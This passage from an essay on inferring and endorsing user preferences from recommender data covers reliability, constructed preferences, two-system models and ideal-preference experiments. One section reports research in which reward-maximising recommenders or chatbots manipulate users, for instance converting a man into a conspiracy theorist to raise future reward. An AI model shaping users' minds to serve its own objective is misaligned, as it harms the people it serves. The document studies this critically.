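Here $r(t)$ is the correlation between two sessions $t$ years apart, and $R$ is the reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. A share $c$ of the reliable differences can change, and $s$ determines how much of that part persists from one year to the next. Random error lowers the correlation at every interval, and the correlation falls further as the changeable part fades. For example, with $R = 0.6$, $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, it is 0.54 after one year and 0.40 after five, but it never falls below 0.30 because the rest of the reliable differences last.

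The estimated reliability was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported frequencies and 0.25 for games and similar tasks, such as lotteries. Reliability also varied widely between activities. Among the reported frequencies, for example, it was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for unethical behaviour. So behaviour isn't always less stable than self-descriptions, and a platform's record of a daily habit might resemble the smoking data more than the lottery data. Correlations fell as the time between measurements grew, but the fitted curves showed long-term stability as well as change.

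Different measures of risk preference correlated at only 0.17 on average, and differences in their reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well they agreed. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore doubt that the measures capture one underlying thing. This limits what a modeller can conclude from a stable axis in the latent space, because a person's position on that axis could stay the same for years and yet might represent how she describes herself, with little bearing on the risks she takes in a particular setting.

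The correlation between two measurements can also be high when everyone's preferences have changed. If every viewer's taste for crash videos fell by the same amount over a year, the correlation between the two years would be 1, because the differences between viewers would stay the same. Similarly, a model retrained each year with the same prior could give our viewer the same user vector both times, even though her taste had fallen, because the vector describes how she differs from other people.

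### Preferences made up on the spot

So far, noise has meant error in reporting a preference that already exists. Many psychologists hold, however, that people often form a preference only when they need one, using whatever the question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) traces this view to work by Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others. One kind of evidence is that people's preferences depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but asked a higher price to sell the second bet. No single reward function fits both answers, so a model trained on comparisons and a model trained on ratings might learn opposite rankings for the same person.

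Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec ran the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. They asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more, even though the digits were irrelevant. The amounts were therefore arbitrary, but the ranking still made sense, since nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines.

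Stable answers on a retest don't prove that a person had a preference before anyone asked. If she remembers offering 30 dollars for a bottle of wine, she may offer about the same amount next month, even if her first offer was the result of an accident.

People who defend lasting preferences can reply that single choices waver mostly when the options are close, as a fixed preference with ordinary noise would predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose rewards for two options differ by 2 picks the better one 88 per cent of the time and, if asked twice, gives the same answer 79 per cent of the time. If the rewards differ by only 0.2, the figures are 55 and 50.5 per cent. The results on "slightly better" answers and on difficult moral scenarios therefore fit both this view and its rival.

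Framing experiments are a better test, because noise should not push answers in a consistent direction. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. A fixed preference over outcomes can't explain this unless we also assume a bias. But the general factor in the risk study correlated at 0.85 over six months, so people can't be making it up separately for each question. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants to relatively persistent values. They also note that making a choice changes later preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

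Both views can therefore be right about different preferences. A person may have a lasting preference for honest answers over flattering ones but no prior view on whether a particular reply should have four paragraphs or five. A user vector fitted to many of her choices between similar replies will contain a number for each, and a reader cannot tell from these numbers alone which preference she had before she made the choices.

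### A lasting part and a momentary part

A model with one static vector for each person has to average over her moods and settings. Suppose our viewer made 80 of her 100 choices at night and picked crash videos in 70 of them. She made the other 20 in her workshop and picked crash videos in 3. The total is still 73, so the static model still infers a reward difference of about 1 in favour of crashes. That estimate is wrong for both settings, since the difference that fits her choices is 1.9 in favour of crashes at night and 1.7 against them in the workshop.

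Always predicting a crash video would be right 73 per cent of the time. A model given the setting could predict crashes at night and woodworking in the workshop, and would be right 87 per cent of the time. The static vector would also change with her timetable. If she started spending half her viewing time in the workshop, crash videos would fall to about 51 per cent of her clicks and the inferred reward difference would fall to almost 0, even though she would be choosing as before in each place.

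A modeller can give the two parts separate variables. In the simplest version, the reward difference in session $t$ is

$$d_t = u + w_t$$

where $u$ is the same in every session and $w_t$ varies around zero. In a VAE, one encoder could compute $u$ from the person's whole record while another computed $w_t$ from the current session. The usual penalty helps to keep the parts separate. Moving a mean from 0 to 1 to represent a lasting taste costs 0.5 once in $u$, but 10 in $w_t$ over 20 sessions. If the settings are known, the modeller can let $w_t$ depend on the time of day or the device. If moods last, it can depend on its own value in the previous session. Kanwal and Tran also mention models that allow abrupt switches, which would suit someone whose tastes change when she has a child.

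Separating lasting tastes from momentary influences requires data from several sessions. Suppose the two each have a variance of 1 across people and sessions, and each choice adds noise with a variance of 4. If the modeller averages 100 choices from one evening, lasting tastes account for only 49 per cent of the variance in the result. If the 100 choices come from 20 evenings, five from each, the share is 92 per cent. More choices from one evening reduce the noise but not the effect of that evening's mood.

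"Lasting" here means only constant across the recorded sessions. If our viewer watched videos only when she was tired, the effect of tiredness would be part of $u$, and no calculation could remove it. A modeller with data from both settings must still decide how to weight them. Counting every click equally gives more weight to nights, because she watches more then. Counting each setting equally makes her appear nearly indifferent.

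### When the system changes the person

All the methods above assume that measuring preferences doesn't change them, but a recommender also decides what people see next. Ashton and Franklin describe several ways this can change preferences. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and a recommender exposes many of them to the same popular items. Chaney and colleagues' simulations kept tastes fixed. If tastes change, correcting the clicks for exposure will give a better estimate of the new tastes but won't recover the old ones.

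In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. For example, a viewer might at first pick crash videos half of the time, so a model that always predicts a crash video is right 50 per cent of the time. If she picks them 90 per cent of the time after months of recommendations, the same model is right 90 per cent of the time without learning anything. An analyst who saw only the rise in accuracy might conclude that the model had learned more about her preferences.

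One way to check whether the preferences are stable is to test a frozen copy of the model on new behaviour. If the copy predicts a person better now than when its training ended, the gain can't come from learning, so her behaviour or her circumstances must have changed. To find out whether the recommender caused the change, the platform could show random videos to a randomly chosen group for several months. It could then offer all users the same set of videos and compare that group's choices with everyone else's.

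Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when it can alter the person it serves. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's cognitive state at time $t$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the reward function she has in that state. Two natural objectives are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

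where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the system's action and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows. The sum on the left scores every action by the preferences the person has at the time. The sum on the right scores them all by the preferences she started with.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If each showing is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is +100 after three showings and +800 after ten, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Such a system can manipulate Bob without intending to, because his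 mind is one of the things that affect its future reward.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his reward function, the best policy is to show them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The same could happen with a user vector that a company computes once and then uses to train a personal chatbot. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns because its user approved of them at the start.

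They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people might not want, and others are so restrictive that the system should do nothing in many settings. They also show that you can't always tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable, since a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, our viewer might dislike her first Spanish lessons but come to love them once she could follow a conversation. With the right numbers, her case would be mathematically identical to Bob's.

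Ashton and Franklin discuss a proposal to penalise a recommender for shifting people's preferences away from where random recommendations would have taken them. They object that this would also penalise changes that users welcome. Someone who discovered woodworking through a recommender may be glad of it, but a comparison with random recommendations would measure how far her tastes had moved without showing whether she minded.

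## Whether the person would endorse the recovered preferences

Only the viewer can judge whether a change in her tastes was welcome, and premise 6 concerns judgements of this kind. It holds if she would endorse the preferences in her user vector after informed reflection.

The main argument against the premise is that a person's conclusions after reflection depend on facts she may not know and reasons she may not have weighed yet. Those facts and reasons don't influence a click she makes without thinking. Like Frankfurt's three addicts, two viewers can therefore have identical records and reach opposite conclusions about them. A method that uses only the record must give both viewers the same vector, so it misdescribes the endorsed preferences of at least one of them.

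This argument covers only unreflective behaviour, and most records also contain some considered acts, such as subscribing to a channel. But a model trained to predict behaviour may make little use of them. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so systems trained for prediction mostly learn them. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the VAE's training objective shows how it could arise. Suppose that encoding a late-night habit makes each of 80 clicks 10 per cent more probable. The log probability of the record then rises by $80 \times \ln 1.1$, or 7.6. Suppose also that a considered wish to learn Spanish affects only one event, a subscription, and that encoding it makes that event one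 and a half times as probable. The gain is 0.41, less than the penalty of 0.5 for moving a mean from 0 to 1, so training would strongly favour encoding the habit over the wish.

### A user with two systems

A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may want the host to refill it or to take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of online platform users, in which each user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. The names come from psychology, but the model relies only on the difference between impulse and deliberation.

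The user watches one item after another, and system 1 reacts first to each. With probability $p$, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. For every item watched, the user also gives up $W$, the value of what they could have done with the time. Before each visit, system 2 estimates the value of the whole session, including the part that system 1 will control, and the user stays away if that value is negative.

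Suppose the first two videos of an evening are worth 1 each to our viewer, later ones are worth nothing, and every video takes up time she values at 0.3. If she stops after two, her net gain is $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$. If system 1 keeps her watching for ten, her net gain is $2 - 3 = -1$. A platform that counts videos watched would record five times as much engagement in the ten-video session.

For a user who does visit, the expected number of items and the expected utility for system 2 are

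$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items watched while system 2 is still interested, and the second covers the items watched afterwards because of system 1. The table uses the viewer's figures, with $v = 1$ and $W = 0.3$.

| Videos on offer | $q$ | $p$ | Expected videos | Expected utility |
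|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on system 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Lasting interest for system 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Strong pull on system 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Even stronger pull | 0.5 | 8/9 | 10, if she came | −1, if she came |

In the last row the viewer foresees the loss and doesn't visit. If a platform slowly increased the pull on system 1, engagement would climb to about 6.7 videos and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only this pull changes, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

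The viewers in the middle two rows have the same average session length, although one gains 16 times as much as the other. Collecting more session lengths would not help the platform tell them apart, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the probability of every session length unchanged.

Appealing to system 1 isn't always harmful. Suppose that videos with more pull are also better, so that $v$ rises steadily from 1 to 1.6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. With $q$ at 0.5, the viewer's utility rises from 1.4 to a peak of 1.7 when $p$ is 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when $p$ is about 0.89, where engagement is highest. A platform that raised engagement in small steps would at first help her and later harm her, and it couldn't tell from its measurements when the change happened.

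Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a modeller needs to separate a reward from a planner. It is plausible for potato chips, but forward-looking plans can also be mistaken. Someone who always plans to work through the weekend and always ends up gardening instead might decide, on reflection, that gardening was the better choice.

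### What deliberate acts reveal

A defender of behavioural data can reply that people often act on reflection, as they usually do when they come back to a platform the next morning, cancel a subscription, or set a limit on their viewing time. In the two-system model, system 2 controls every decision to visit, so visits are evidence of what the user wants on reflection.

A visit is weak evidence, though, because it shows only that the viewer expects to be no worse off for it. A viewer who gains 3.2 and a viewer who gains 0.2 both visit. Quitting is more informative, but by the time a viewer quits, the platform has already served her badly.

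Setting a time limit can be strong evidence that a viewer would regret her viewing on reflection. Suppose that half of the viewers with a certain record would regret their viewing, and that 20 per cent of those viewers set a limit, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The probability that a viewer would regret her viewing then rises from 50 to 91 per cent if she sets a limit, but falls only to 45 per cent if she doesn't. Most people who would endorse a change never show it in their behaviour, so a modeller can't treat the lack of a limit as consent.

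Deliberate acts also need interpreting. A parent may have set a usage limit, and a person may cancel a subscription in anger and regret it the next day. Researchers have tried to build methods around particular acts, and each method depends on an assumption about what the act means.

### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer what benefits a user from when she comes back. They give her two vectors, one for what appeals to system 1 and one for what is useful to system 2. A session that matches either vector makes another visit more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

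$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \Big[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t - t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t - t')}\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate and the sum runs over the times $t'$ of her earlier visits. The numbers $\alpha_1(t')$ and $\alpha_2(t')$ depend on how well the items in the visit at $t'$ matched her two vectors, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how fast each effect fades.

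In most of the simulations, $\beta_1$ is 4 and $\beta_2$ is 1. Suppose a session scores 0.4 for both impulse and utility. Immediately afterwards, impulse adds 1.6 to the rate of visits and utility adds 0.4. One unit of time later, impulse adds 0.03 and utility adds 0.15. Quick returns therefore mostly reflect impulse, and later ones mostly utility. The method can estimate the two vectors separately by comparing the sessions that lead to quick returns with those that lead to later ones.

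Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would determine both vectors if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions are varied enough, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders often break the last condition, because they update their suggestions after each visit.

The mathematics doesn't show which of the two vectors represents what the user values. The researchers assume that the one with longer-lasting effects does, on the grounds that people get bored with content that only tempts them. They leave long-term addiction out of the model, although a mistake would matter most there. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would keep returning to the drug for years, so the method would classify it as useful to him. It could make the opposite mistake about a video that helps someone fix her tap, because she has no reason to return after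 watching it once.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behave as the model assumes. To test the effect of the gap between the two fading rates, they used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A real person visiting ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Fewer sessions would give rougher estimates. The researchers suggest that a platform could pool data from people who behave alike, but the result would describe the group more than any one person in it. They also cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together. Return visits may therefore be a better guide than clicks to what a platform's users value on average, even if they are a poor guide to what one person values.

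### Ratings and choices

People usually think more about a film when they rate it than when they pick it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build a method on this difference. Each item has an enrichment $e$, which is its lasting value to the user, and a temptation $a$, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest choice score, and her rating depends on a separate score:

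$$\text{choice score} = w_c\,e + (1 - w_c)\,a \qquad \text{rating score} = w_r\,e + (1 - w_r)\,a$$

The method assumes that $w_r$ is larger than $w_c$, so that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices.

When ratings and choices disagree, this assumption is enough to show which item is more enriching. Suppose the viewer chooses crash videos over Spanish lessons but rates the lessons higher. Because her ratings give more weight to enrichment than her choices do, the lessons must be more enriching, whatever the exact weights are.

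When ratings and choices favour the same option, the exact weights can determine whether that option is more enriching. Suppose crash videos beat woodworking by 4 on the choice score and by 1 on the rating score. If ratings reflect enrichment alone, crash videos are more enriching by 1. But if $w_c$ is 0.25 and $w_r$ is 0.75, typical values in the paper's simulations, woodworking is more enriching by 0.5, and the ratings favour crash videos only because they partly reflect temptation.

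Anwar and colleagues also tried the method on film ratings from MovieLens. They assumed the ratings reflect enrichment alone, simulated the missing click data from the dates of the ratings, and estimated each film's temptation with their own model. They treated these estimates as the truth. Their recommendations gave users more enrichment than recommendations based only on ratings or only on clicks. This is evidence that the method works if the model is right, but nobody asked the MovieLens users whether they would endorse the results.

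Even with a correct estimate of enrichment, a recommender that aims to serve our viewer also needs to know what tempts her, because she may not choose what would enrich her most. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film nearly four hours long, from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. Suppose a Spanish lesson is worth 8 to our viewer, but she would take it only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise do something worth 1. Recommending the lesson is then worth 1.7 on average. If she would watch a woodworking video worth 5 60 per cent of the time, with the same alternative, recommending it is worth 3.4.

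### An explicit signal

Twitter (now X) let people click "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used this button to define value. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable for each notification and assumed that nobody who clicks the button values the tweet. This assumption, along with some others, let them estimate how strongly every other action indicates value.

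As a simplified example, suppose people value 500 of 1,000 notifications and click "See less often" on 100 of the other 500, or 20 per cent. Now suppose they open 400 notifications and click the button on 30 of them. If they again click it on 20 per cent of the notifications they don't value, then 150 of the opened notifications are unvalued and 250 are valued. An opened notification therefore has a 62.5 per cent chance of being valued.

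But people may be more likely to use the button after opening a notification, because they have seen enough to judge it. If they use it on 30 per cent of the unvalued notifications they open, only 100 of the opened ones are unvalued, and the chance rises to 75 per cent even though the counts are the same.

This problem arose with the real data, which covered three days of notifications to millions of users. In one version of the model, opening or clicking on a notification had no direct effect on the use of the button. In that version, a person who clicked had a 32 per cent chance of valuing the tweet, below the 50 per cent that the researchers had assumed for notifications in general. After they allowed for the effect, the chance was 65 per cent for a click and 93 per cent for a reply.

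Milli and colleagues preferred the second version partly because its results matched what they expected, for example that a reply indicates value more strongly than a click. Checking a measure against such expectations is normal practice in psychological testing, but here the researchers' own ideas about value helped shape the result. They also assumed that people valued none of the notifications the platform had sent at random. They say a full evaluation should compare the measure with surveys and check whether users complain or leave when a platform uses it.

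The method has no user vector, so a reply counts the same for everyone, including someone who replies mostly when angry. A modeller could let the probabilities differ between people, but most people rarely use the button, so there would be little data on each person. Our viewer might never click the button on a crash video at midnight, when she most wants another one.

### Asking people what they would ideally want

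The most direct evidence comes from *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social-media posts about news articles. Participants said how inclined they were to read each article now and to save it for later, how much they *actually* wanted to read it, and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers used each person's responses to 42 of the articles to train one set of models to predict the actual ratings for the other ten, and another set to predict the ideal ratings.

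In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts but did not give the two ratings. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles: the one with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table compares the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model would have recommended different articles. All rows except the first are averages on a seven-point scale.

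| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The people who received ideal-preference recommendations were also willing to pay about 19 per cent more for the service. So a platform that judged the two systems by clicks would choose the one that people valued less on most other measures.

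This is good evidence that a person's behaviour can help predict her ideals, because the personalised predictions beat predictions that were the same for everybody. But the researchers trained the models using 898 people's answers about their ideals. Without those answers, people's responses to the posts could not have shown which articles they would ideally want to read. The responses were also more deliberate than ordinary clicks, since saving an article for later is a kind of plan.

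An ideal rating isn't quite an endorsed preference, either. The ideal-preference models tended to recommend articles like personal finance tips over ones like a story about a paternity scandal, and people may say they want worthy articles because it sounds good. Someone who thought carefully might still choose to read ten minutes of gossip after work, especially since people enjoyed the actual-preference articles more. The experiment measured reactions to a single article right after reading, so it can't show whether people would stand by their answers a month later.

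An experiment on Twitter by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and others compared engagement-based ranking with what people said they wanted. According to Anwar and colleagues, people were more satisfied and felt fewer negative emotions when political tweets were selected by their stated preferences, such as posts from accounts they followed, than when they were selected for engagement. The finding concerns political tweets, which may provoke more unwelcome reactions than woodworking videos do. Following an account is also a rough statement of preference, because people can dislike many posts from accounts they follow.

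### Letting people move their own point

A platform that can ask people about their ideals could also show them their user vectors and let them correct them. PECAN, Heramb Nemlekar and colleagues' method for personalising robots, does something close to this. It learns a simple map of styles from human demonstrations, and the user chooses a style by clicking a point on the map. If she picks a defensive driving style, for example, an autonomous car applies it to braking, overtaking and joining a motorway. In the researchers' user studies, people generally liked choosing a style directly, particularly once they were familiar with the map.

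In the toy model of crash and woodworking videos, our viewer's clicks put her at 0.49, where the predicted chance that she picks a crash video is 73 per cent. Suppose she corrects her point to −1, where the chance is 12 per cent. The old point is still the better prediction of what she will click at midnight, but she is asking the platform to use the new one to choose what to show her. If the platform treats her request as just more data for predicting clicks, a few more nights of crash videos will pull her point back to where it was.

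The correction means little unless she understands what she is changing, and she could hardly make sense of 512 unnamed axes. A platform could instead show her a sample week of recommendations from each of several points in the latent space and let her choose. Even then, she could only choose from styles the model had learned from other people. She might also choose a week of Spanish lessons because she would like to be someone who takes them, then avoid the platform altogether.

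Anwar and colleagues suggest offering people a choice at sign-up between an engagement-based recommender and one designed for enrichment. They predict that, if people do have two selves, everyone would choose the enrichment recommender, because the forward-looking self would make the choice. That is plausible for a calm initial decision. To find out whether the choice lasts, a platform could ask everyone again after a month, including people who had stopped visiting.

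### Whether there is an endorsed preference to find

Corrections and surveys help most if reflection would lead a person to a definite answer. *Ideal-adviser* theories of value explain what that answer would be. In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. The adviser's wants for herself don't count. A version of our viewer who knew everything would already speak Spanish and have no use for lessons, but she might still want the actual viewer to take them.

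Critics such as David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that such an adviser could exist or would have any authority. Some ways of life are open only to people who have never known another, so nobody could learn from experience what all of them are like. The order in which the adviser learned things might also affect what she came to want. And a person who knew so much might differ so greatly from the viewer that her advice would have no more authority than a stranger's.

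A defender can drop the requirement of full information. Thinking about a few relevant facts, such as how badly she sleeps after watching crashes, doesn't make the viewer a different person. If she would reach the same ranking whichever facts she considered first, there is good reason to call that ranking hers. If the order matters, she may have no single endorsed preference on that question, and a model that assigns her one would then be wrong. Researchers could partly test this by giving people the same facts in random orders and comparing their conclusions.

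The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a more radical objection. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists then try to work out what the inner agent wants by removing the shell's effects, a process the three call preference purification. They see no psychological basis for believing in the inner agent, and no reason to expect that removing errors would leave a consistent set of preferences.

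Their objection applies to the canteen. Suppose the woman takes whichever is at the front of the counter, the chocolate or the fruit. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, she may feel more like eating chocolate when it is in front of her. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, so correcting mistakes can't show which she truly prefers.

This argument is strong for preferences that depend only on the display, but weaker where a person has an aim and fails to achieve it. Ron asked for the wrong medicine because he wanted to get well, and we can say he made a mistake without imagining a second, rational Ron inside him. An endorsed preference can also be new, since people often form preferences only when they need them. If the woman thinks about her lunches and decides on fruit, she may not have preferred fruit all along. In that case, a model can't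 *recover* her endorsed preference from last year's choices. At best it can predict what she would decide, and it would need evidence about how people like her decide when they think about it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject preferences as the target. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. A norm might forbid a recommender from exploiting tired viewers, much as a bartender should stop serving a drunk customer. The platform could follow this norm without knowing whether any particular viewer would endorse her late-night clicks.

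Norms of this kind could prevent some of the worst mistakes, and they would protect the viewer even if her user vector were wrong. But a good assistant would still have to find out what she wants, because two viewers protected by the same norms may still want different things from the same evening. If one would choose Spanish lessons on reflection and the other would choose crash videos, the assistant has to find out which viewer wants which, and it may have to ask.
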